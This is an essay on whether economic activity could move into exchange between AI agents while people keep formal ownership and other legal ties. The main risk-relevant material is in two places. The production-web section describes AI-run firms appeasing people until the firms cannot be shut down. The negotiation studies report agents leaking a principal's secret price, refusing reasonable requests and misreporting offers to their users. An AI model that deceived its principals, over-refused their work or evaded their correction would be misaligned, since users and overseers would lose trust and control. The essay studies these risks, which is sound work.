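# Could economic activity move into exchange between AIs while staying formally tied to human markets?

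## What an AI-only economy is, and what could tie it to people

An AI-only economy is an economy, or a large part of one, in which AI agents decide what to make, what to buy and where to invest. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks, including buying and selling, with little direction from a person. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent might be told to use $100,000 to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to find suppliers, agree prices and pay for services, and some of the sellers it meets may be agents too. AI-to-AI exchange is any transaction in which AI agents make the decisions for both the buyer and the seller, whoever legally owns the agents. The AI sector consists of the firms and systems in which AI makes most production, purchasing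 and investment decisions.

Could most of what matters economically come to happen inside that sector while its formal connections to people stayed in place? People would still own the companies, states would still issue the currency, courts would still hold someone liable, and shoppers would still buy part of the output. "AI-only" is therefore a slight exaggeration. The case to examine is an economy in which people keep these roles but their presence may no longer make much difference.

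The question here is who makes economic decisions and whose wants those decisions serve. Whether AI takes people's jobs is a separate question, about who does the work and earns wages. Economists have written a good deal on it; *We Won't be Missed*, for instance, is a chapter on what happens to work and labor's share of income once computers can do every valuable task. A farm run entirely by robots could still grow whatever the people of the nearby town order. The farmhands would have lost their jobs, but the townspeople would still decide what the farm grows. By contrast, a warehouse could employ five hundred people to pack parts that one AI purchasing system ordered from another, for a factory that makes parts for further factories. It would be hard to say which person's wants that work serves, even though people are doing it. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws much the same distinction,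 describing the change as one in who carries out economic action and noting that a firm can use plenty of AI tools without handing its decisions to them. The two questions are linked in one way, since people who earn no wages need some other income to keep buying.

### The formal ties

Five ties could persist through such a shift: ownership of firms, money issued by states, sales to households, taxes, and legal responsibility.

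Ownership is the tie that law and statistics rely on most. Statisticians compile GDP under the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard. According to the United Nations, its 2025 edition keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 one. The SNA's chapter on economic units, the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, recognises only households and legal or social entities, such as corporations and governments. To qualify, a unit must be able to own assets, take on debts and be legally responsible for its decisions. An AI agent does not qualify, so whatever it buys is recorded as a purchase by the firm or person behind it. The same chapter describes corporations as ultimately under the control of their shareholders, which the classification assumes without requiring anyone to check each firm.

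*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws denying AI legal personhood and that at least six other states have bills under way. One of these, in the Missouri House of Representatives, would prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Delaware is instead considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) reports a state plan of this kind under which a business would need only one human. These approaches may differ less in practice than they appear to, because Missouri's bill would void the appointment of an AI director but would presumably allow a human director who signs whatever the AI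 recommends.

Money is a weaker tie, because a shared currency shows very little about who makes the decisions. Firms keep their books and pay their taxes in state-issued currency, and an AI firm that never sold anything to a household could do the same. Even a special currency for AI agents probably wouldn't remove this tie. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider such currencies and conclude that they would still have to connect with existing markets and financial regulation, because agents will also deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money.

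Sales to households are the tie most people have in mind when they say the economy exists to serve consumers. The SNA's definitions include a version of this idea. Corporations, except central banks, do no final consumption, while households consume and governments consume on the population's behalf. If a company run entirely by AI bought a billion dollars' worth of electricity, statisticians would not count the purchase as final consumption.

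Governments collect part of what firms produce as taxes and spend it on public services or pass it on to households. This tie to people depends on what governments tax. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, the entire tax system is built on the assumption that labor income exists. If wages shrank, the tie would weaken unless governments taxed profits, capital or sales more heavily.

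Legal responsibility could also tie AI activity to people. California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defenses, including evidence about what they could have foreseen. This matters because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and users are giving agents ever more general instructions. They see two ways to keep someone accountable. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to register under an identified person or firm, who would answer for all its actions. Or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, letting a claimant sue the agent itself, provided it held assets a court could seize.

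The corporate model could fail at the proviso. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that an owner can create AI entities at almost no cost, and so can spread one business over a great many of them, each with hardly any capital. A victim could then sue one of these entities but would collect almost nothing.

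### When a tie is only nominal

Zucca's empty defendant is an example of a nominal link, which is a tie to people that exists in law or in the accounts but no longer lets human purchases or instructions change what the AI sector does.

Suppose two people each own a controlling stake in a different AI-run company that makes mining equipment. The first votes for the company to make hospital beds instead, and within a year its factories are doing so. The second casts the same vote, but the AI management replies with a four-thousand-page analysis that no human can assess, recommends mining equipment, and gets its way that year and every year after. A share register would show no difference between the two owners. They differ in whether their company would have done something else if they had wanted something else.

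The same test works for the other ties. A fine carries influence if the prospect of paying it changes how an AI firm behaves, but very little if it is imposed on a shell company with no assets. Household purchases carry influence if buying less of a product leads firms to make less of it and its inputs. Influence will usually be a matter of degree. For example, a shareholder may be able to sell the company but not know how to redirect it, and a government may be able to raise a tax rate but not decide where new factories go.

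A nominal link can also pay people very well. The beneficiary of a family trust may receive a large sum each month and have no say in how the trustees invest. People could be in the same position if an AI sector sent them dividends or tax-funded transfers. They could be well off for a long time without being in charge, but without that control they couldn't do much if the payments stopped.

### How the accounts would record it

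National accountants distinguish intermediate purchases, which are used up in current production, from final demand, which covers consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) illustrates the difference with a kayak maker. The firm's revenue from kayaks is its gross output, and the fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy that go into them are intermediate inputs. Revenue minus those inputs is value added, which is divided among the firm's one employee, taxes and profit. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries. Gross output is larger because it includes all sales, even those of intermediate inputs. GDP leaves these out because the price of a kayak already covers the fiberglass, so adding the fiberglass maker's sales would count the same material twice.

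The United Nations' *Introduction* to the SNA classifies the goods a firm uses in production by how long they last. If the firm uses a good up within the accounting period, normally a year, the good is intermediate consumption. If the good serves in production repeatedly for longer than that, buying it is investment, which is part of final demand. GDP therefore excludes an AI firm's electricity as an input but includes its purchases of servers and robots.

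Suppose an AI sector sells 1,000 units of value in a year. Other AI firms buy 750 as inputs and 200 as capital goods, and households buy the remaining 50. For simplicity, the sector buys nothing from outside, and there is no government or foreign trade.

| Who buys, and for what | Gross output | GDP | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms, as inputs | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| AI firms, as capital goods | 200 | 200 | 0 |
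| Households | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |

Gross output is 1,000, GDP is 250 and household consumption is 50. Calculating GDP from the production side gives the same figure, as 1,000 of sales less 750 of inputs. That 250 is also income. If the sector employs no one, all of it is profit, before any allowance for wear on the machines, and belongs to whoever owns the firms. If those owners are people, the accounts show people earning 250 and consuming 50, with the other 200 going back into machines. The accounts don't record whether anyone chose that division.

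### Three meanings of "consequential"

The claim that most consequential economic activity has moved into exchange between AIs could mean that AIs account for most of the spending, that they take most of the physical resources, or that their actions have the most influence over what happens next. One of these can be true without the others.

Spending is the easiest to count, but the AI share depends on which spending is included. In the example, AI firms make 95% of all purchases but only 80% of those that enter GDP. The 95% figure also depends on how firms are organised. If some of them merged, so that 400 of the 750 in inputs passed between departments of one company, recorded sales would drop to 600, even though the same machines would be making the same things and GDP would still be 250.

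A share of physical resources means a share of the electricity, land, metal and machinery. Hadfield and Koh, drawing on the theoretical literature, describe an AI system used in production as able to make either goods for people or more copies of itself. Every megawatt used for one is unavailable for the other. Prices are a poor guide to how resources are divided between the two. If the 50 that households buy is food and heating, and the 200 of capital goods is largely software, households may well use more land and fuel than the AI firms' investment does, while spending a quarter as much. But AI firms could just as easily use more resources, by buying enormous amounts of cheap power.

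Influence may have little to do with either. Automated trading programs probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hadfield and Koh say wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Those programs can have used only a tiny share of the economy's electricity. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "permeability" for how much events among AI agents affect the human economy, and the reverse. The crash suggests that permeability can be high even when the agents' share of resources is tiny.

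Human influence can also be large where the human share is small. Suppose the households in the example halve their purchases, from 50 to 25, and every unit of final output, whether a consumer good or a machine, needs three units of inputs. If the AI firms were building their machines to supply households later, and they respond to weaker sales by cutting their own investment from 200 to 100, final output falls to 125 and inputs fall to 375. A cut of 25 in household purchases has then halved gross output to 500. Economists call the demand for those inputs and machines derived demand, because it exists only when someone wants the product at the end of the chain. If the AI firms instead use the spare capacity to build 25 more units of machines for themselves, gross output stays at 1,000 and GDP at 250, and the households' link to the sector has become very nearly nominal. The accounts were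 identical in both cases before households cut their purchases.

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* explores how economic activity could drift away from human wants through a series of steps that are each profitable, while people keep formal ownership for much of the process. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) likens purchases to votes that give a purpose to all the production behind them, even when no human takes part in it. Tomašev and colleagues treat the degree of separation between the AI and human economies as a design choice, though one that no single actor can make alone. These views differ on whether an economy needs human buyers, whether owning the machines means directing them, whether people can tell if the output serves them, and whether the shift has already begun.

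## The view that activity can drift away from people while they keep formal title

Some writers think an economy could drift away from people without any AI rebelling or breaking the law. Companies would only have to keep making decisions that seem sensible at the time, with each one making them need people a little less. Owners would keep their shares throughout.

### The battery company

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes technology will improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother in the suburbs buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make money, but everyone connected with it wants the money or the batteries for reasons unrelated to business.

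Then an algorithm replaces the inventor in designing batteries, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so a board acting for its shareholders would approve them all. Next, the company's shares pass from people to a venture capital fund that an algorithm runs. Finally, the customers change, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. Alexander asks readers to imagine the same thing everywhere, with automated banks lending to automated companies that supply other automated companies. They would build mines, roads and factories, and the economy would show all the usual signs of growth.

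Alexander contrasts this with an economy that "points outside itself", meaning that its production eventually serves a non-economic purpose, such as getting a child to soccer practice. In the fully automated version, mines supply the steel for robots, which dig more mines.

Of these replacements, only the change of customers cuts the company off from people. With robot workers and a software chief executive, it can still make batteries for family cars and pay its profits to retired people. Alexander gives no profit motive for the change of customers and just asks the reader to suppose that the car buyers have gone. The earlier replacements need only ordinary cost-cutting, but this one needs trade that can continue without a human consumer at the end.

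He offers a toy example of such trade. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, so the two could go on supplying each other whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. They could keep this up only if each robot produced at least as much steel as it took to build. Suppose a robot produces ten tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new one takes six tonnes to build. A hundred robots would produce 1,000 tonnes, with 600 needed to replace them and 400 left for extra robots or for sale. If a robot took twelve tonnes to build, the trade would dwindle unless somebody outside kept paying for it.

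Alexander doubts that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose. The earliest companies must have sold to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so all production should trace back to human demand unless a loop forms by accident. People also financed the first companies, which should make them the ultimate shareholders, though he isn't sure of this. As an example of an accident, he cites two pricing algorithms that pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million. The example is a little weak, because a price can soar without anyone producing anything.

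He also describes a slower kind of accident. If a hundred companies stand between a raw materials firm and any human customer, and each serves the next slightly imperfectly, the raw materials firm could be doing something nobody wants. If each link kept 99% of the purpose of the one before it, only about 37% would remain after a hundred links. But errors needn't accumulate like that, because a supplier that sends the wrong part usually loses the order. Drift would build up only if buyers along the chain didn't notice it or didn't mind it.

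Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. But he thought a similar future could follow if AI improved without an intelligence explosion.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, adds a commercial reason for automated companies to deal with each other. In its story, technology firms sell software that advises managers on running a company more profitably, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. One firm develops a version that can do software engineering, including improving the management software. Companies that insist on keeping people in central roles can't match their competitors' prices, and eventually they either automate or close.

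Speed then affects whom a company trades with. An automated company can negotiate many deals quickly, but only with partners that respond as quickly. Suppose a manufacturer's software redesigns a product in an hour. One supplier's software quotes for the new part within a minute, while another supplier's sales team needs three days. If the prices are similar, the manufacturer will choose the faster supplier, because waiting would waste much of the time it saved by automating. It will do this without any instruction to avoid people, and its choice gives the slower supplier a reason to automate too.

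The network becomes a self-contained "production web" once its members can supply everything the others need. Critch and Russell name companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, and freight and logistics, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers. Builders put up factories, utilities power them, and the factories make machines for the mines, builders and utilities. The group as a whole has to make more than it wears out. The web could still sell to outsiders, but it wouldn't need to buy anything from them.

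At first, the companies in the story keep supplying people with cheap goods because selling large quantities at low prices serves their goals. They learned these goals by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a loose mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. The sales also make interference less likely. In an earlier version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines that nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is meant to protect consumers, who are doing very well. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies then have no reason to appease anyone, and in the story they go on to use up farmland,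 drinking water and oxygen.

Critch varies the details of the story to show how little they matter. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. Companies may abandon banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow, or the banks may automate as well. (Such currencies are a fairly common prediction. In Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), Jack Clark also expects AI agents to trade in money designed for them instead of for people.) Where governments demand detailed reports on companies' activities, some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter ones either follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and infers that correcting or closing one company might not stop it.

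The story's weak point is its account of the companies' goals. A company that faithfully served its shareholders could join the same network, trade just as fast and give them the proceeds. The companies in the story don't do this, because they copy how executives behaved instead of finding out what shareholders want. Boards might make things worse by telling their AI managers to consult them less often, since consultation slows the company down and rival boards have stopped insisting on it. That could explain how small errors go uncorrected, but it doesn't show that the errors would grow until shareholders got nothing.

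Competition might also favor companies that reinvest everything over companies that pay their owners, but this effect can be quite slow. Suppose two groups of owners earn the same rate of return, and one reinvests all of its returns while the other spends 5% of them. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 100-fold, the second group's has grown about 79-fold. The wealth of a group that spent half its returns would have grown only tenfold. So owners who spend modestly could keep most of their relative position through a very large expansion, while those who spend a large part of their income would fall well behind.

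### What happens when the economy stops needing workers

"Gradual Disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit and co-authors published in January 2025, begins its economic argument with why economies serve people as well as they do. A version appeared at a machine learning conference that year as Kulveit and colleagues (2025), *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence the economy deliberately, by choosing what to buy and whom to vote for, but the paper argues that the economy also serves them because it can't run without their work and judgment. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A company that needs workers has to pay them enough to turn up, and the wages give them money to spend. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate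 them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could remove this protection:

- **Competition.** Companies that keep people in jobs AI does better or more cheaply lose business to companies that don't. Duvenaud adds that this could happen even if everyone were fond of people. Once machines were better surgeons, a hospital that let a human operate would look irresponsible.
- **Scalability.** Training another surgeon takes years, but a company that has one capable AI system can make another for the price of the computing power.
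- **Gaps in regulation.** Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. If the rules for AI lag behind, the law itself makes replacing workers cheaper.
- **Early disinvestment.** Students, employers and governments may stop paying for long training before AI can do the job, because they expect the training not to pay off. There would then be fewer skilled people, and companies would have even more reason to use AI.

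Many economists would object that people will always have something to sell. Under comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at every task can trade usefully by doing the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, which frees the better worker for other things. Duvenaud accepts this but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce. He notes that employers wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, argues that comparative advantage matters because the better worker can't do two jobs at once, whereas the owner of an AI system can start another copy. An employer would then have little reason to pay a person more than the copy costs to run.

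Mainstream economics offers some support for this view. Restrepo (2025), in the chapter *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce what a worker does, and labor's share of GDP converges to zero. Wages could still rise while labor's share falls. If output grew a hundredfold while total wages doubled, labor's share would drop from, say, 60% to 1.2%. The result supports the claim that production could stop depending on workers, but by itself it doesn't imply that they'd be poor.

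Companies may also depend on workers' savings, which *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models as a source of funding for investment. As it automated more jobs, an economy could need much less of workers' labor but still rely on their savings to help pay for new machines. "Breakaway" is the paper's name for the point at which saving and investment sustain themselves without that money. Technical ability alone doesn't determine when this happens.

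### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people have plenty of money and goods but a shrinking share of the economy and less and less influence over its direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even basic necessities.

Suppose GDP is 100 and people consume 80 of it. Some decades later, GDP is 10,000 and people consume 400. They are five times richer, but their share has fallen from 80% to 4%. The other 9,600 might go to data centers, mines, power stations and robots, which count toward GDP as investment. People could therefore lose relative power even as GDP and human wealth rise. Their share could stay high only if they kept finding more to buy, and Alexander jokes about how far-fetched those purchases might become in an economy that spans the galaxy.

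A 4% share would count as relative disempowerment in the paper's sense only if people couldn't have redirected the other 9,600. Owners may have preferred to reinvest it.

Relative disempowerment could become absolute through competition for resources whose supply is hard to expand. If AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy twentyfold, and people's spending on them rose only fivefold, people would get a quarter as much of both, even though GDP could keep growing. Landowners would gain from the higher prices, so the effect on people would depend heavily on who owned the land. Politics could have a similar effect. Duvenaud expects growth-minded companies and governments to come to see people as "meddlesome parasites" who claim a large part of GDP and contribute little to it.

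*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared", but treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. A rich population that no longer directed its economy might still be able to regain control, particularly if it noticed the loss early.

### What the argument has to assume

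The economy could drift away from people in this way only if AI can do nearly all the work and companies hand that work over to it. Losing the work must also weaken people's influence, and their other sources of influence must fail to make up for the loss.

Kulveit and co-authors assume that AI will improve as much as their argument requires. They argue in detail that companies would then hand over work to AI. This is the best-supported part of their case because it relies on a familiar kind of cost-cutting.

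The link between work and influence is much harder to establish. Duvenaud bases it mainly on history, noting that Western states came to treat people well during the two or three centuries when free and educated populations helped economies grow. But many other things changed over that period. Norway's government receives a lot of oil money that requires little of its citizens' labor, and Norwegians have kept control of it, although they already had a working democracy when the oil arrived. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) also objects that the argument assumes today's institutions serve people reasonably well without accurately measuring how well they do. If institutions already serve people badly, AI has less to spoil, but people are also less able to notice and correct a problem.

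The authors may also underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that their account includes only feedback that worsens the danger and depicts society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke political movements and serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and these could slow or reverse the process. The criticism applies less to Critch's production web, in which people ask their governments to shut the companies down and the governments find they can't without a civil war. But even there, serious opposition comes only after people depend on the companies, and the story would go differently if it came sooner.

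Duvenaud's main hope is that people will have AI advisers that are truly on their side and can warn them in time. He says this might not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as with a world war, and because governments may not let ordinary citizens have AI that would help them organise against the government. He also thinks a slow loss of influence would probably end in something faster, such as a coup, once AI ran much of the military.

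People who stopped working would still have chiefly their property and their purchases. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", and the dispute is largely about whether people who own capital can still direct it. Kulveit replies that property rights are often just database entries, which are worth something only while a state is willing and able to enforce them. He adds that standard economics assumes consumers are human. If AI systems came to own capital and had goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too. That would explain how the battery company in Alexander's story still has customers after the car buyers disappear. But it requires AI systems with their own goals and money to spend, and a company can use AI to cut its costs without either.

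## The view that human purchases and instructions give AI trade its purpose

The truck batteries in Alexander's story could still serve people. The trucks carry ore, the ore becomes steel, and a factory may turn the steel into a car that a family is waiting for. The demand for the batteries is then derived demand, because it comes from the family's demand for the car, however many automated companies are in between. People can also give AI trade a purpose through their instructions. When an AI agent haggles for someone, the deal arguably belongs to that person, much as a house sale belongs to the owner and not to the estate agent.

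### Where internal goods get their value

McAllester works out derived demand for an economy with no people in production or management. He relies on a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who developed linear programming in 1939, a method companies or governments can use to plan production.

The model economy consists of goods and processes. Process k, which might be baking, runs at a rate zₖ and uses up some goods to make others. The amount of good i left over for people is

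xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

Endowᵢ is the natural supply of the good, and Outₖᵢ and Inₖᵢ are the amounts that process k makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. No xᵢ can be negative, because processes can't use more of a good than there is. If xᵢ is positive, people buy what is left over at a market price pᵢ. If xᵢ is zero, the good is internal, like an engine that goes into a car instead of being sold separately. McAllester sets pᵢ at zero for internal goods, since no person buys them. He then assumes that the economy's purpose is to maximize Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, the total value of what people buy.

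Engines obviously aren't worthless, so the theorem gives each internal good a shadow price λᵢ, which is a value imputed from what the good contributes to things people buy. A production plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would raise the value of people's purchases, if and only if there are shadow prices, none of them negative, at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In symbols:

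Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ) = 0 for every running process k, and ≤ 0 for every idle one

Suppose there are 60 units of energy. Each unit of compute takes 2 units of energy, and each meal takes 3 units of compute and sells for 12. The energy is enough to make 30 units of compute, which are enough for 10 meals. A meal breaks even if its 3 units of compute are worth 12 in total, so λ(compute), the value of one unit, is 4. A unit of compute breaks even if its 2 units of energy are worth 4 in total, so λ(energy) is 2.

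| Good | Quantity | Value of one unit | Total value | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60 | 2 | 120 | Compute firm |
| Compute | 30 | 4 | 120 | Meal firm |
| Meals | 10 | 12 | 120 | People |

Sales total 360, and two-thirds of them are between automated firms. If ten more automated firms bought and resold the goods without adding any cost, that share would rise to 92%, and people would still be buying the same ten meals for 120. Exchange between AIs can therefore make up a very high share of sales in an economy that exists entirely to feed people.

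The internal values also change with what people want. If people would pay only 6 for a meal, compute would be worth 2 and energy 1. If they stopped wanting meals altogether, both would be worth nothing. If a film took 5 units of compute and sold for 25, a film-maker could pay 20 for the compute and make a profit of 5. The original plan would no longer be optimal, because 15 units of compute could make three films worth 75 instead of five meals worth 60. The film-maker wouldn't need to know anything about meals, since the price of compute reflects the value of the meals people would give up.

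The theorem is a fairly strong reply to Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots. If the robots run on energy, they use something worth 2 a unit, and the loop sells nothing to people that would cover that cost. The loop therefore makes a loss at the theorem's prices and stays idle.

McAllester accepts that purchases are unequal votes, since rich people get more of them, and he thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The distribution of income also matters in the example, because the meal and compute firms only break even and the whole 120 goes to whoever owns the energy. People can afford the meals only if they own the energy or receive money from those who do.

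### What the theorem takes for granted

Kantorovich's theorem connects every internal price to an objective, but it also holds for objectives other than human purchases, the one McAllester chooses. Suppose an AI firm also counts as a final buyer and will pay 5 per unit of compute for its own expansion. The 30 units are then worth 150 to the firm, compared with 120 as meals. The price of energy rises to 2.5, and nobody makes meals unless people will pay at least 15 per meal. Every running process still breaks even. The reply to Alexander therefore depends on ruling out machines as a source of demand, which is what he and McAllester disagree about.

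Production may also continue after it has lost its value to people. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model firms that each run one machine on electricity from a fixed supply. The machine's software determines how much of the output becomes new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes consumer goods. Firms choose how much electricity to use but can't rewrite the software. If most machines make exactly one replacement each, and a copying error creates a type that makes 1.01, that type grows 2.7-fold relative to the others over a hundred generations.

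If buyers could perfectly identify machines that make only other machines, the market could price them at zero, and firms would give them too little electricity to spread. But if the information is even slightly unreliable, small errors spread faster than prices can contain them. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes also consider the case where buyers can't tell machines apart at all. Machines and electricity are then both priced at zero, as derived demand implies, yet the machines use all the electricity.

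That outcome would probably be easier to escape than it sounds. At those prices a firm earns nothing by running its machines, so it would lose nothing by switching them off. Hungry consumers would badly want it to, but in the model they have no way to act on this. Still, the outcome is a counterexample to the idea that an economy must shut down once it makes nothing people want.

McAllester acknowledges that his theorem describes a plan that is already optimal, whereas a real economy would have to approach one through repeated adjustments while technology changed. Prices would change along the way, so the system would have to keep measuring what people will pay. He asks whether the automated pursuit of this objective might have "alignment vulnerabilities" but doesn't answer. One difficulty is that the model gives internal goods a market price of zero by convention, so the system could overlook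 something people would like but no firm has offered them. For example, if people would pay 7 for a unit of compute of their own, but the system put it into meals, where it is worth 4, no existing price would reveal the waste.

Prices also depend on who does the shopping. Suppose people's AI agents pay 15 for meals that people value at 12. The price of compute then rises to 5 and the price of energy to 2.5, and firms along the whole chain respond to demand that doesn't reflect what people want. So derived demand can keep an automated economy tied to people only if their agents buy roughly what people would have bought themselves.

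### Agents that bargain for people

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, discusses agents as representatives of a principal, the person or firm that deploys them. It describes demand for agents as derived, meaning that people want agents for what they can get through them rather than for their own sake. Someone shopping for a gas grill, for example, uses an agent because they want a good grill at a good price. They might delegate because the agent would choose better than they would, or because it would choose about as well and save them the trouble.

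The saving matters because it lowers what the economist Ronald Coase called transaction costs, which include the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep to them. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that cheap agents would make many worthwhile deals possible for the first time. In one of his examples, a parent whose child has asthma uses an agent that quotes a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and either pays or sends the truck the other way. Today the parent and the company would never negotiate, because it would take far too much time.

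Krier calls such an agent "a fiduciary extension of yourself". Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, similarly envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives". If they are right, more AI-to-AI exchange could give people more influence over the economy, because wants that had been impractical to express, such as a quieter street for the asthmatic child, would begin to affect prices.

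A small trial offers some support. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. An AI model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, and after that nobody could intervene or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent judged his taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he probably would not have bought himself.

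*Agentic Interactions* (2026) tests more directly whether people's instructions still matter once agents take over. Participants wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and the experiment paired these agents with various counterparts. Results varied systematically with who had written the instructions, often more than with the information or code the agents shared. The variation was at least as large as when people negotiated for themselves. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers' goods did sell for about $6 more, but almost entirely because those sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The agents apparently responded much more to the prices people wanted than to instructions on how to bargain.

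People may even gain more by letting agents trade for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 participants, groups gained most when agents traded autonomously, though participants preferred agents that only gave advice. Those who received advice often changed or ignored it, partly to fit cautious social norms, and this reduced the group's gains. They weren't necessarily making a mistake, since someone who turns down a profitable offer because it seems rude has expressed a preference that a measure of total gains leaves out.

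### How closely agents follow their principals

An agent that bargains for one person has to talk to another, and its habit of helping whoever it is talking to can make it disloyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car seller who tells an agent to ask for $15,000 and to keep her minimum of $12,000 secret. A buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him. Li and Shi tested 13 AI models in situations like this. Nine failed the person they represented in less than 20% of trials, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests. Written rules about loyalty didn't solve the problem, because reducing leaks tended to increase refusals. Results varied between releases from the same developer, so they are a poor guide to newer models. Li also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he works for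 Pine AI, which sells agents for disputing bills.

Some failures become rarer as models improve. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between AI buyers and sellers. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But the division of the gains depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. No principal had asked for any of these divisions. A principal who understood the system could still influence the result, because the strongest factor was how patient the prompt told the agent to be.

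Staying involved while an agent negotiates can get its user a better deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared 11,200 negotiations with and without an involved user on one side. An involved user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7%, but a user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" made no real difference. The agents without an involved user had a full description of what their user wanted, so knowing a user's preferences wasn't enough to get the best payout. The gains were largest in games where the two sides divide a fixed amount, and close to zero in the two games that reward finding a trade good for both, so much of the advantage would presumably cancel out if everyone supervised their agents.

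Agents also misled or unduly pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. The users in these experiments were AI models, and real people might catch more or less of this.

Agents' mistakes don't necessarily stop the wider economy from reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices will still reflect people's wants if each consumer is small compared with the market, and if the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. If 500,000 agents each buy one meal too many and another 500,000 each buy one too few, firms still make the right number of meals. The errors don't cancel if the agents share a bias towards a particular marketplace, or if a seller has learned to manipulate them all in the same way. Either could easily happen if most people used agents built on the same few models.

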